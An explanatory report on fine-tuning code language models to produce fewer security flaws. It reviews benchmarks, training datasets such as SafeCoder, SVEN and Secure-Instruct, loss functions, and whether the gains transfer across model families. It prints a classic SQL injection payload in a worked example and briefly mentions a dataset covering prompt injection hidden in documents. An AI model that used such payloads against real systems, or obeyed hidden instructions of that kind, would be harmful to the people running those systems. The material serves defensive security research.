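# Fine-tuning code models to write more secure code, and whether the gains transfer across model families

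## What fine-tuning for secure code tries to change

Fine-tuning for secure code means training a code-writing language model further so that its programs contain fewer security flaws. Systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and GitHub Copilot, and open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download), already turn plain-English requests into functions, files or whole applications that run. Programmers now rely on them heavily. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) puts the AI-generated share of new code at Google at about 50% by early 2026. Code that does its job can still contain flaws that let an attacker in, and someone who only checks that it runs will not notice them.

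### A working answer with a hole in it

Suppose a programmer asks for a Python function that looks up a user by name in a database. The obvious solution builds the query by joining strings:

```python
def find_user(db, name):
    query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

The secure version is no longer:

```python
def find_user(db, name):
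    query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?"
    return db.execute(query, (name,)).fetchall()
```

Both versions return the right row for "alice", so both pass an ordinary test. But if someone types `' OR '1'='1` as the name, the joined version makes those characters part of the query. The query's condition is then true of every row, and the function returns the whole table. In the other version, the question mark is a placeholder, and the database receives the name separately from the query, so it searches for a user with that exact name. The safe and unsafe programs differ by only a few tokens, the word fragments in which a language model reads and writes.

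This flaw is SQL injection, number 89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of software flaw types maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. Other entries also appear in this report. In cross-site scripting (CWE-79), a web page includes untrusted text without escaping it. In path traversal (CWE-22), a crafted file name makes a program access files outside its intended folder. In log injection (CWE-117), a line break in user input lets an attacker forge log entries. Researchers label training examples and test tasks with these numbers, so they can state which kinds of flaw a model's security training covered.

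A static analyser or a dynamic test can find these flaws automatically. A static analyser examines code without running it. CodeQL, the analyser used in *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (Yan, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025), treats a program as a database and queries it for known weaknesses. A dynamic test runs the program on hostile input, such as the name above, and checks what happens. Analysers are convenient, but they miss insecure code that matches none of their rules. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) cites a check of Copilot's output in which CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18.46% of samples and human inspectors found it in 73.84%.

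Studies report one of two numbers. The *secure rate* is the share of generated programs in which the checker finds no target flaw, even if the programs don't work, so a function that does nothing counts as secure. The *joint rate* is the share that are secure and also pass the functional tests.

### Why models reproduce such flaws

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text that includes public code. It minimises the sum of −log *p*(next token | the tokens before it), which does not distinguish safe code from unsafe code. If public programs that start a query as shown above continue with a closing quote and a plus sign more often than with a question mark, the model learns that proportion.

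Two studies provide direct evidence of such copying. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviews one in which researchers gave Copilot the code surrounding places where human developers had once introduced a vulnerability in C and C++ programs. Copilot reproduced the vulnerable code more often than the later fix, though less consistently than a human developer would. Much stronger models do something similar. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) removed code from real projects with known vulnerabilities and had AI agents write it again without network access. Security experts then audited 20 failed attempts per model. GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the vulnerability, and Claude Fable 5 reproduced code verbatim most often of the six models.

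The same habit helps the programmer when the usual way of writing something is safe. One weakness on the list, CWE-347, is the failure to verify a cryptographic signature properly. Across the 32 models that Santos de Moura and colleagues tested, 73% of the working Go programs for this weakness were insecure, against 4% of the Python ones. The insecure programs check the signature but accept any algorithm of the expected type. The usual Python library will not decode a token unless the caller names an algorithm, so nearly all the Python programs name one. The models therefore seem much more likely to be following learned convention than reasoning about attackers.

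After pretraining, instruction tuning turns the text predictor into an assistant through supervised fine-tuning on pairs of a request and a good answer. "Good" mostly means that the answer does what the request asked, and most requests do not mention attackers, so the joined query counts as good. SafeCoder, a 2024 method, therefore adds security examples to instruction tuning.

Comparisons of finished models suggest that ordinary tuning for code does little for security. *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), a report by the security company Veracode, found that models built for coding were no more secure than general-purpose ones. *AI-Generated Code Is Still Insecure (and Getting Faster)* (Trent, 2026) gives the averages as 51% and 52%, respectively. Among the large models from Alibaba's Qwen family that Santos de Moura and colleagues tested, the code-specialised Qwen 3 Coder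 was clearly the least secure on six of the 16 weaknesses they examined most closely. This evidence is indirect, because neither comparison tunes the same pretrained model with and without the code-specific training.

Security has also improved as code models have improved in general. In all seven families that Santos de Moura and colleagues followed over three releases, the newest large model produced more code that was both working and secure than the oldest. Across thirteen current models, Kadam found a correlation of 0.97 between programming contest scores and joint rates, the share of programs that are both working and secure. Part of that correlation is arithmetic, because a joint rate rises when more programs work, even if security does not improve. But the stronger models also had fewer analyser findings per thousand lines. In all seven families, however, some of the working code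 still fails the security tests.

### Changing the default

A model may write insecure code because its training never taught it the defence, or because it leaves out a defence it can describe. The tests suggest that the second happens often. In a July 2026 study by Ilya Kabanov, described by Lagonsin (2026) in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, some models wrote the exact defence into their planning notes and then produced a vulnerable program. Wu and colleagues reran four of their models with one extra sentence asking for secure code. The joint rate rose by 15.6 to 21.5 percentage points for three of them, but by only 1.1 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Kabanov's reminder had a smaller effect, 1 to 8 points on tasks inside existing projects. The two studies used different tasks and mostly different models, so it is hard to say how much a reminder helps in general, but neither reminder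 came close to solving the problem.

More elaborate procedures help more but take more computation. When Kabanov had the models write a threat model first and add a security review afterwards, 47% to 56% of answers were working and secure, but the process took four to five times as much computation. Fine-tuning is an attempt to do the extra computation once, during training, so that the model writes secure code by default. For a request that does not mention security, it should raise the probability of the placeholder query relative to the joined one, without making the model worse at programming.

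Full fine-tuning updates every parameter in the model, while adapter methods keep the original parameters fixed and train a small added set, called an adapter. LoRA, a common kind of adapter, adds the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, to a weight matrix *W*, so that the model computes with *W* + *BA*. If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With *B* at 4,096 by 16 and *A* at 16 by 4,096, the adapter holds about 131,000, less than 1% as many. Another kind of adapter is a set of learned vectors that the model processes as if they came before the prompt. Adapters take little compute to train and little space to store, and a user can detach them.

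### Leading models in late 2026

The most widely reported figures come from Veracode (2026), which sells code scanners and runs its own tests. In October the average pass rate in those tests rose to 62%, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73%. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, broke down the results by flaw. The models passed on SQL injection 83.7% of the time and on weak cryptography 87.4%, but on cross-site scripting only 18% and on log injection 12.6%. Current models therefore mostly avoid flaws like the joined query above. Log injection is harder because the programmer has to trace user input through several functions to see whether it reaches a log.

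Part of the headline gain may come from newer models joining the list, since Veracode tested 11 models in July, when the average was 56%, and 18 in October. Vonk also points out that the four flaw types average 50.4%, well below 62%, and Veracode does not explain the difference. These are rates of secure code and don't measure whether the programs work.

The tests below count only programs that work and are secure. The figures all come from prompts without a security instruction. Kabanov's test is from July, and the others are from October.

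| Test | Who ran it and who paid | Joint rate |
|---|---|---|
| BaxBench, 392 web back ends | Kadam, at the software company Cerby, which paid | 56.2–58.5% for three closed models; 40.4–52.5% for leading open-weight models |
| CWEval, 119 short functions | Kadam, same funding | 72.8–74.9% closed; 56.7–69.4% leading open-weight |
| LSCBench, 450 tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities | Wu and colleagues, at the National University of Singapore and Alibaba, which supplied the computing | 16.4–25.1% for six models |
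| Kabanov's study, 200 tasks | Ilya Kabanov; the security company Checkmarx paid | 24–36% for four models |

*BaxBench* (Vero et al., 2025) reported that the best model at the time, OpenAI's o1, produced working code for 62% of tasks, and that exploits succeeded against about half of each model's working programs on average. The best models of late 2026 produce code that is both working and secure for close to 62% of tasks. That is a large improvement, but more than four back ends in ten are still either broken or open to attack.

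The models passed LSCBench's functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, so weak programming ability does not explain the benchmark's much lower figures. Wu and colleagues deliberately favoured vulnerabilities whose fixes spread over many files and lines in large projects. Yet the size of the task seems to matter less than the type of flaw. Joint rates were the same or higher when an agent rebuilt a large part of a project than when it filled in one function, possibly because the code around a gap steers the model towards the original, vulnerable solution. Across flaw types, the rates ranged from 34.3% for memory safety, where the defence is often a bounds check next to the code at issue, to 0.7% for information exposure, where someone has to decide what data a reply may reveal. Alibaba has an interest in the results, since its Qwen3.8-Max was used to help write the tests and was also evaluated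 on them, ranking near the middle.

Checkmarx said it neither designed Kabanov's tests nor influenced the conclusions. Security vendors gain from alarming numbers, but the university-led results are no more reassuring. Santos de Moura and colleagues at Ruhr University Bochum ran CWEval on a $600 API budget and found that 13% of GPT-5.6 Sol's programs and 28% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's worked but failed the security test.

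### Four things "transfer" can mean

Suppose a team fine-tunes a model from Llama, Meta's open-weight family, on Python pairs like the one above until it reliably writes queries with placeholders. The question of whether the gain transfers could then refer to four different experiments.

The team might test the same trained model on material that its security training didn't cover, such as path traversal instead of SQL injection, JavaScript instead of Python, or a request inside a large project instead of a single function. A kind of flaw that appears in the test but not in the security training data is called a held-out CWE. The model may do worse on this material, because models trained to repair vulnerabilities have usually overfitted to the flaws and the language in their training data, according to Yan and colleagues. Even without security training, a model that avoids a flaw in one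 setting may not avoid it in another. The best model in LSCBench was secure on 25.1% of tasks, but it handled the same vulnerability at all three sizes of task in only about 12% of cases.

The team might instead repeat the training on Qwen, or on a larger Llama, with the same data and loss. Each model needs its own training run, so only the recipe transfers. Success would show that the recipe does not depend on some peculiarity of the original model, but not that either model writes secure code for a CWE held out of training.

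Much of the training data can come from a model, which may limit how well it works for other models. A team may collect Llama's insecure answers, correct them, and train on the result. How much this data would help Qwen depends on how far the two make the same mistakes, and current models do so only in part. Santos de Moura and colleagues found log injection in nearly all the working programs from every family, but the families differed sharply on cross-site scripting. Of the 450 LSCBench tasks, at least one of the six models secured 198, but all six secured only 19. Examples of a shared weakness should be useful to many models, but those that reflect one family's particular habits may teach another family little.

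Finally, the team might try to move the learned parameters themselves by attaching the Llama adapter to another model without retraining. This would save the most work but is also the most demanding option. LoRA matrices fit only weight matrices with the same dimensions, and even then training has adjusted them to one model's internal representations. The adapter may work directly on a closely related model, such as another version tuned from the same pretrained Llama. The team would generally need to convert it before using it on Qwen.

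## Building the training data

To fine-tune a model for security, a team first needs examples that each contain a request and a secure answer. Many also include a vulnerable answer to the same request, so that training can make the secure answer more likely and the vulnerable one less likely. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, treats the source of this training signal as the main question for methods that change a model's parameters. The team can collect examples from public code where programmers fixed a flaw, or have a strong language model write them. It then has to check the labels, decide how much surrounding code to include, and choose which flaws and languages to cover.

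### Mining repairs from public code

Programmers save changes to a project as commits, each with a short message describing the change. A commit that repairs a flaw provides a pair of examples, the code before the repair and the code after it. SafeCoder, the method that adds security examples to instruction tuning, gets most of the variety in its examples from such commits. In *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, He, Vero and colleagues (2024) started with commits from public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub and filtered them in two passes.

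The first pass, which took little compute, kept commits whose messages contained keywords for a particular CWE. It dropped those that touched more than two files or 40 lines, since large changes usually add features or reorganise code. In the second pass, CodeQL analysed the whole project before and after each remaining commit. A commit counted as a repair if CodeQL found a given type of flaw before it and none of that type afterwards. The pipeline then extracted the functions that the commit had changed, and GPT-4 wrote a short request that fitted both versions and did not mention security.

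| Stage | What was left |
|---|---|
| Public GitHub commits | over 145 million |
| After the keyword, file-type and size filters | 150,000 |
| Projects that CodeQL could analyse | 25,000 |
| Repairs confirmed by CodeQL | 1,211 |
| After rebalancing and cleaning | 465 pairs, 23 CWEs, 6 languages |

That is about one usable pair for every 312,000 commits. The drop from 150,000 to 25,000 occurred because CodeQL failed on the other projects, typically when it could not find the libraries they depended on. The surviving data therefore probably favour projects that are easy to build. In the final step, the team removed some examples of over-represented flaws and a few samples that CodeQL had probably misjudged. It also added ten examples of null-pointer errors (CWE-476), because those from GitHub were too similar.

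He and colleagues trained on the 465 pairs plus the hand-checked pairs from SVEN, a 2023 method, for a total of 1,268 pairs covering 25 CWEs.

### Having a language model write the examples

Synthetic data avoid the need to search for existing examples. HexaCoder, by Hajipour, Schönherr and colleagues (2024), uses CodeQL to identify a flaw in a program and a language model to repair it. The original and repaired versions form a training pair.

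*Secure-Instruct* (Li, Rabbi and colleagues, 2025) built its training data from MITRE's descriptions of 44 types of software flaw, known as CWEs. The team gave these pages, with their sample code, to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model wrote ten deliberately vulnerable programs for each of 78 combinations of flaw and language, 1,560 in total. The team kept the 475 programs that two static analysers, CodeQL and SonarQube, agreed contained the intended flaw. The models then wrote five fixes for each, the analysers checked those, and the team removed any that closely resembled the test tasks. This left 856 pairs covering 25 of the 44 CWEs.

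A second version of the recipe skips the vulnerable program. The models write secure code directly, and the team keeps the programs that pass both analysers. This produced 15,600 examples covering all 44 CWEs, and generating the secure code cost about $224. But these labels are weaker than they look, because a program can pass without defending against the flaw if it never does anything risky. The same group pointed out in an earlier study that a C file containing only print statements has no vulnerabilities but teaches nothing about security.

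Li and colleagues fine-tuned four small models from 2023, all far weaker than today's leading models. They used SafeCoder's training method for the pairs and ordinary instruction tuning for the secure-only examples. They also tested two models that the SafeCoder team had released. The first test, CWEBench, has 93 tasks covering the same 44 CWEs, and its secure rate is the share of all generated programs in which CodeQL finds no flaw. The second test, CWEval, has 119 tasks, and its joint rate is the share of tasks for which the model's one program passes both functional and security tests.

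| Model and measure | Before | SafeCoder | Secure-Instruct, pairs | Secure-Instruct, secure-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B, secure rate | 47.6% | 60.6% | 64.4% | 69.8% |
| Mistral-7B, secure rate | 51.5% | 60.4% | 61.3% | 66.4% |
| CodeGen2-7B, secure rate | 48.8% | – | 49.0% | 57.0% |
| StarCoder-1B, secure rate | 55.4% | – | 63.4% | 67.5% |
| CodeLlama-7B, joint rate | 8.9% | 7.1% | 22.9% | 22.9% |
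| Mistral-7B, joint rate | 12.5% | 11.5% | 17.9% | 18.3% |
| CodeGen2-7B, joint rate | 7.4% | – | 7.2% | 7.5% |
| StarCoder-1B, joint rate | 6.1% | – | 7.4% | 7.4% |

The paper's headline gains are relative, which makes them sound larger. The 46.6% improvement in CodeLlama-7B's secure rate is a rise from 47.6% to 69.8%, or 22.2 percentage points. The average improvement of 28.5% on CWEBench is 14.4 points. On CWEval, CodeLlama-7B's 157.3% improvement is a rise from 8.9% to 22.9%. The conclusion also cites a 140.8% improvement on CWEval without naming the baseline, which is SafeCoder's two models. Compared with the original models, the average relative gain is 56.6%, or about 5 points, and nearly all of it comes from CodeLlama and Mistral.

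Some of CodeLlama's gain may reflect better programming in general. With the secure-only data, its score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, rose from 25.5% to 35.6%. That can't be the whole explanation, because SafeCoder's version also improved on HumanEval, to 32.0%, while its joint rate on CWEval fell. Training on pairs lowered the other two models' HumanEval scores, from 15.3% to 8.1% for CodeGen2 and from 11.7% to 6.7% for StarCoder. The secure-only data lowered StarCoder's score by less than a point and slightly raised CodeGen2's.

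Seed material also affects which tests are fair. Because Secure-Instruct learns from MITRE's sample code, its developers left tasks based on those samples out of CWEBench. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) raises the same concern about SecurityEval, an older test set drawn from MITRE's pages.

### Why code from before a repair may not be vulnerable

Many vulnerability datasets label every function changed in a repair as vulnerable before the commit and secure after it. This mislabels functions when the commit also includes unrelated changes. Suppose a programmer replaces a query built by joining strings in `find_user` with one that uses a placeholder and, in the same commit, adds a `limit` argument to `list_users`, a function that never handled untrusted input. The dataset then labels `list_users` as vulnerable without the argument and secure with it. A model trained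 on this pair learns that adding a limit is a security measure.

SVEN avoided such pairs through manual inspection, which is laborious and limited the dataset to nine CWEs and two languages. SafeCoder's before-and-after check automates part of this work by rejecting commits that only sound like security fixes. Its limits on files and lines also reduce unrelated edits. However, the check applies to the whole commit. Once CodeQL confirms that a flaw is gone, the pipeline takes every function the commit changed, so the old `list_users` could still enter the dataset. The "secure" examples have a similar weakness because CodeQL checks for one type of flaw at a time. A function labelled secure against SQL injection may still write user input straight into a log.

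The check must also discard some real security repairs. If CodeQL has no rule for a flaw, the project looks clean both before and after the repair, and the pipeline discards the commit. Of the projects that CodeQL could analyse, 95.1% failed the check. The published counts do not separate the commits that were never security repairs from the repairs that CodeQL could not recognise.

### When the same analyser labels the data and scores the model

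SafeCoder used CodeQL both to select its mined training examples and to test whether the trained models wrote secure code. Many of the test tasks were adapted from sample programs in CodeQL's own repository. This overlap can make training look more successful than it was. Suppose an analyser treats web output as safe whenever the program passes it through an HTML-escaping function, which protects ordinary page text but not text inside a script. A program that escapes text and then puts it in a script would enter the training data as secure, training would make similar programs more common, and the final test would count them as secure.

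If we ignore false alarms, the measured secure rate is the share of programs that are secure plus the share with flaws that the analyser misses. Training on analyser-approved code can raise either share, and the analyser cannot distinguish between them.

The size of the second share is disputed. *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?* (Mou, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compared CodeQL with human experts on three sets of model-written programs. CodeQL agreed with the experts on only 56% to 71% of the programs, and its secure rates were 34 to 37 percentage points higher than theirs. The check of Copilot's output described earlier, in which CodeQL found a quarter of what human inspectors found, also suggests that CodeQL misses many vulnerabilities. But when Li and colleagues manually reviewed 291 programs that CodeQL had passed, they judged every one secure. Chance cannot explain a gap that wide,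 so the reviewers must have examined very different programs or applied different standards.

The results in the table above are another reason for caution about analyser labels. CodeLlama trained with SafeCoder gained 13 points on CWEBench, which relies on CodeQL, but lost 1.8 points on CWEval, which runs tests. Secure-Instruct's secure-only data raised StarCoder's secure rate on CWEBench by 12 points, but the share of its CWEval programs that passed the security tests fell from 16.2% to 15.5%. The two benchmarks contain different tasks, so analyser bias may explain only part of the difference. Data labelled by analysers can still be useful. After training on examples that had passed checks by CodeQL and SonarQube, CodeLlama passed CWEval's security tests 33.7% of the time, up from 17.8%.

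Researchers can instead run the code to check whether it is secure. *Toward Secure Code Generation*, which criticises earlier benchmarks for relying on noisy analysers, introduces CodeSecEval, a set of 255 Python tasks covering 77 CWEs. Each task has an insecure and a secure implementation that researchers can execute and check. Writing tests for this takes more work than running an analyser over a repository, and none of the mined datasets described here has them.

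### How much code each example should hold

A repair usually changes a small part of a program. SafeCoder's mined programs average 367 tokens, of which about 33 (9%) are in the changed parts. If training weights every token equally, most of the signal comes from code that is identical in both versions. *SoK* describes this as a signal "washed out across unchanged code". Two remedies are to count only the changed tokens in the loss and to shorten the example.

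In *An Exploratory Study on Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Secure Code Generation*, Li, Rabbi and colleagues (2024) tested the second remedy. They merged three existing vulnerability datasets into one containing 4,900 repair commits from 580 projects, which changed 14,622 C and C++ files. From these commits they made four training sets, containing whole files, the functions around the changed lines, the nearest enclosing blocks (such as the body of a loop), or the changed lines alone. They fine-tuned CodeGen2-7B and CodeLlama-7B on each set, without showing the models the vulnerable versions of the code. Each original and tuned model then wrote 780 programs per language, and CodeQL checked the ones that compiled. The table gives the share of compiled programs that were secure, for models trained with LoRA.

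| Training data | CodeGen2, C | CodeGen2, C++ | CodeLlama, C | CodeLlama, C++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0% | 62.4% | 60.4% | 59.7% |
| 14,622 files | 58.8% | 62.4% | 60.7% | 61.4% |
| 32,244 functions | 60.1% | 64.2% | 60.3% | 65.1% |
| 79,464 blocks | 62.4% | 63.6% | 60.7% | 61.7% |
| 1,240,407 lines | 59.1% | 60.8% | 56.3% | 59.4% |

Training on functions and blocks worked best. Whole files barely helped, and single lines left three of the four rates lower than before, perhaps because a line alone does not show when the protection it adds is needed. Even the best gains were small, at 6.4 points for C (CodeGen2 trained on blocks) and 5.4 points for C++ (CodeLlama trained on functions).

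CodeLlama's gain in C++ disappears if programs that fail to compile are counted. Training on functions cut the share of its C++ programs that compiled from 82.4% to 67.6%, so the number of secure programs fell from 384 to 343, even though the secure rate among programs that compiled rose. CodeGen2's gain in C remains, with the number of secure programs rising from 403 to 444.

Most of the failures the team examined were semantic errors rather than syntax errors, and the most common was using an undeclared name. A function cut out of its file refers to names declared elsewhere in that file, so training on fragments may teach models to make this error. But training on whole files also reduced the share of programs that compiled, to 77.1%, so fragments are at most part of the cause. With IA3, an adapter with even fewer trainable parameters than LoRA, CodeLlama's programs compiled about as often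 as before, but its secure rate in C fell with every training set.

On HumanEval's C++ problems, CodeLlama scored about the same after LoRA training on functions or blocks, while CodeGen2 fell from 9.9% to about 7%. Li and colleagues compared the models task by task and found almost no significant differences, but with ten attempts per task, this comparison would detect only large changes.

SafeCoder reported far larger gains on the same kind of model. On its own tests, CodeLlama-7B reached 91.2%, compared with 66.6% after instruction tuning without the security data. Unlike the 2024 C and C++ study, SafeCoder trains on vulnerable code as well as secure code, concentrates on the changed tokens and checks its mined repairs with CodeQL. It also tests mostly on flaws found in its training data. Any of these differences could account for the gap, but no experiment covered here varies them one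 at a time.

### How many examples, flaws and languages

Models seem to learn specific defences from examples of them. In one task from the C and C++ study, the model must return an array element, and the code is safe only if it checks the index first. CodeGen2 included this check in 16 of 30 attempts before training on whole files and 19 afterwards. The team found 88 similar checks in the training data, and 203 passages similar to another task, trimming spaces from a string.

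If gains depend on such matches, coverage matters a lot, but mined data cover flaws very unevenly. Cross-site scripting, SQL injection and unsafe deserialisation (CWE-502, rebuilding objects from untrusted data) make up 209 of SafeCoder's 465 mined pairs, while incorrect file permissions (CWE-732) have only one. The SQL injection pairs are in Go, JavaScript, Python and Ruby, but not Java. Log injection, which even the leading models of late 2026 handle badly, does not appear.

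SafeCoder partly compensates by duplicating examples. If a combination of flaw and language has fewer than *k* examples, SafeCoder copies randomly chosen ones until there are *k*, using a *k* of 20 for coding models and 40 for general ones. In tests on StarCoder-1B with five random seeds per setting, copying raised the average secure rate and made results more consistent, but raising *k* above 20 helped little more. Copying balances the training set but adds no new repairs, so a set with one permissions repair still shows only one way to set permissions.

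Adding examples of new flaws helped much more. Removing SafeCoder's mined pairs and keeping only those from SVEN lowered its secure rate from 92.1% to 74.1% on StarCoder-1B and from 90.9% to 69.2% on Phi-2, a small Microsoft model. The reduced version did poorly on flaws missing from SVEN's data. Saqib, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding*, likewise treat broad, high-quality coverage as one of the two main problems to solve.

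It is less clear whether adding more examples helps. The C and C++ study trained models on 100 to 507 commits that repaired CWE-119 (memory access outside a buffer), the flaw with the most repairs. CodeGen2's secure rate in C rose from 62.5% with 100 commits to 83.3% with 500, then fell to 79.2% with all 507. In C++, its secure rate fell from 81.2% to 62.5%. Across the eight combinations of model, adapter and language, using all the commits instead of 100 raised the secure rate in five and lowered it in three. Each rate comes from three tasks and at most 90 programs, so chance alone could easily move it by five points or more.

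Secure-Instruct offers a better-controlled comparison. When Li and colleagues cut the secure-only set to 865 examples, about the size of the paired set, models trained on the two sets performed almost equally: 61.9% against 64.4% for CodeLlama, and 66.2% against 63.4% for StarCoder. Restoring the full 15,600 examples, 18 times as many, added 7.9 points for CodeLlama and CodeGen2, 4.4 for Mistral and 1.3 for StarCoder. More data helped all four models, but with steeply diminishing returns. The comparison suggests that a team can do without vulnerable examples if secure ones are easy to obtain. It does not isolate the value of vulnerable examples, though, because the two sets covered different flaws and the models were trained on them with different methods.

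### Adding examples of vulnerability detection

A model might also write safer code if it learns to recognise unsafe code. Mou and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 7B Chat, using their benchmark CoV-Eval. Their base set contained 1,200 synthetic programs, each with two differently worded requests. They added 400 examples from BigVul, a dataset of real C and C++ vulnerabilities, to train the model to detect flaws in existing code. The scores below are secure rates, except for HumanEval, which measures whether code works.

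| Training data | CoV-Eval, 54 original tasks | CoV-Eval, 270 harder tasks | Repairing flaws | CyberSecEval | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6% | 58.9% | 43.0% | 23.4% | 14.5% |
| Secure code | 63.0% | 76.3% | 24.5% | 26.3% | 16.0% |
| Secure code and detection | 64.8% | 76.7% | 32.9% | 35.4% | 16.7% |
| General code | 40.7% | 49.6% | 6.1% | 29.1% | 20.3% |
| General and secure code | 53.7% | 74.8% | 11.7% | 29.7% | 18.8% |
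| General code, secure code and detection | 59.3% | 75.2% | 31.5% | 29.7% | 17.1% |

On CoV-Eval's code-writing tasks, the detection examples made almost no difference to the model trained on secure code, adding one more secure program out of 54 and one more out of 270. On CyberSecEval, a separate benchmark, the secure rate rose by 9 points, but it did not change when the training mix also included 20,000 general coding examples. Only repair improved consistently, by 8 and 20 points, but both models still repaired fewer flaws than the original Llama because the other training data had damaged that ability.

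Adding the general coding examples to one model's training improved its HumanEval score. It lowered the model's security on CoV-Eval but raised it on CyberSecEval. In SafeCoder's experiments, ordinary instruction tuning raised the secure rate of all six models by 3 to 10 points. The effect of ordinary code tuning on security seems to depend on the data and the test.

CoV-Eval also has a labelling problem, because the same model, a fine-tuned Llama 3 called VC-Judge, selected the secure training programs and scored the results. VC-Judge agreed with human experts on 74% to 78% of programs, more often than CodeQL did, but its training data included BigVul and programs from CoV-Eval itself. The CyberSecEval scores are therefore better evidence, and they show a benefit from detection data in only one of the two mixtures. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability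 Reward Model* instead uses detection data to create realistic coding tasks that tend to produce vulnerabilities.

### Examples in the form of a conversation

Most of these datasets pair one request with one answer, but *SecureCode* (Thornton, 2026) contains 2,185 four-turn conversations. A developer asks for a feature, such as a login system. The assistant replies with a vulnerable version, an explanation of how to attack it, and a secure version with several layers of defence. The developer then asks a follow-up question, perhaps about testing or heavy traffic, and the assistant answers with advice on logging, monitoring and deployment. Thornton argues that this resembles real use, where an assistant has to keep considering security as a conversation develops.

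The conversations include 1,435 about web applications and 750 about software built around AI models. Some of the latter cover attacks that hide instructions in a document the model reads. The web examples draw on documented vulnerabilities and breaches, but language models wrote the code, and Thornton did not run all of it. Thornton, with help from AI reviewers, scored the quality of the AI examples at an average of 93.8 out of 100. These scores do not measure what a model learns from the examples.

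The assistant's first reply in this format contains vulnerable code, so ordinary supervised fine-tuning would also train the model to write such code unless the loss excludes those tokens. The label above the code may teach the model to treat the code as an example to avoid, but only a test of the trained model could show whether it does.

No such test existed when the dataset came out. Thornton chose eight open models with 3 to 20 billion parameters, from families including Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, and planned to compare each with its original on 219 held-out conversations and 100 new prompts. Further experiments were meant to test whether four turns work better than two. As of February 2026, Thornton described the training as in progress and reported no security results for any of the models.

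## Training on secure and vulnerable versions of the same code

Training on pairs of secure and vulnerable programs requires a loss function that makes the model favour the secure version. SVEN and SafeCoder, two related methods from ETH Zurich, focus training on the few tokens that differ between the two versions. Both methods must also preserve the model's general coding ability, because heavy training on a small set of edits can leave it unable to write working programs.

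### SVEN: a learned prefix for an unchanged model

In *Large Language Models for Code*, He and Vechev (2023) kept the model's parameters fixed and trained two short prefixes, one for secure code and one for vulnerable code. A prefix is an adapter made of learned vectors, which here have the same shape as the model's hidden states, the internal values that the model computes for each token and uses when predicting later ones. For CodeGen-2.7B, a code-completion model with 2.7 billion parameters, the prefix is eight vectors long and adds about 0.1% to the parameter count. After training, the user attaches the secure prefix and can discard the vulnerable one.

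SVEN trains on 803 pairs of vulnerable and repaired programs. Each program has a mask, a list with a 1 for every token that the repair changed and a 0 for the rest. Comparing the two versions character by character gives the most precise mask, but when a repair only adds code, the vulnerable program's mask contains only zeros and provides no training signal. This would happen in one training pair, where the programmer fixed a cross-site scripting flaw by changing `await self.content` to `markupsafe.escape(await self.content)`. SVEN therefore masks secure programs by character and vulnerable ones by whole line.

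The loss has three terms. For a secure training program, let p_sec and p_vul be the probabilities of the next token with the secure and the vulnerable prefix attached, and p_orig the probability without a prefix:

```
L_LM  = − sum over changed tokens of  log p_sec
L_CT  = − sum over changed tokens of  log( p_sec / (p_sec + p_vul) )
L_KL  =   sum over unchanged tokens of  KL( p_sec , p_orig )

total = L_LM + w_CT · L_CT + w_KL · L_KL
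```

For a vulnerable program, the two prefixes swap roles.

L_LM is the ordinary training loss, limited to the changed tokens. L_CT is a contrastive loss, which widens the gap between the probabilities the two prefixes give those tokens. If a secure token has probability 0.9 with the secure prefix and 0.3 with the vulnerable one, L_CT is −log(0.9/1.2), or 0.29. L_CT depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so it is also 0.29 if they are 0.09 and 0.03. SVEN therefore still needs L_LM to make the secure token likely. L_KL uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, to penalise the prefix for changing the original model's predictions in code unrelated to security.

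He and Vechev reasoned that L_KL would not conflict with the other terms, since it applies to different tokens. But training adjusts the same few vectors for all three terms, and the experiments showed a trade-off. On CodeGen-2.7B, raising w_CT from 0.25 to 4 made the generated code more secure and only slightly less likely to work, while higher values made it much less likely to work. With w_KL below 1.6, the model became worse at programming than the original. Above 1.6, the prefix kept the model so close to the original that its code was less secure. He and Vechev chose 4 for w_CT and 1.6 for w_KL, though some other models needed a w_KL as high as 3.2.

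The main test had 18 scenarios, each a partial program for the model to complete, covering the nine flaw types in the training data. The model wrote 25 completions for each scenario. He and Vechev discarded duplicates and programs that did not compile, checked the rest with CodeQL, and repeated the process ten times. The secure rate is the share of distinct, valid programs in which CodeQL found no target flaw. The secure prefix raised this rate from 59.1% to 92.3% for CodeGen-2.7B.

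In one scenario, the model must write code that returns the element at a user-supplied position in a three-item array. The original model often checked only that the position was below 3, so its code accepted negative numbers. With the secure prefix, the model almost always checked both the lower and upper limits. The gains were uneven. When the task was to allocate memory for a new record, the secure rate rose only from zero to about half, and in one test for use of memory after its release, the rate fell by 11 points.

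CodeGen-2.7B lost some programming ability along with this security gain. Its HumanEval score fell from 14.0% to 11.7% when each problem allowed one attempt, a loss of about one correct solution in six. With 100 attempts, the score fell only from 41.6% to 41.0%. The prefix seems to make correct answers less frequent, though the model can still find nearly as many of them with enough attempts. A programmer who takes the first suggestion will still get fewer correct solutions.

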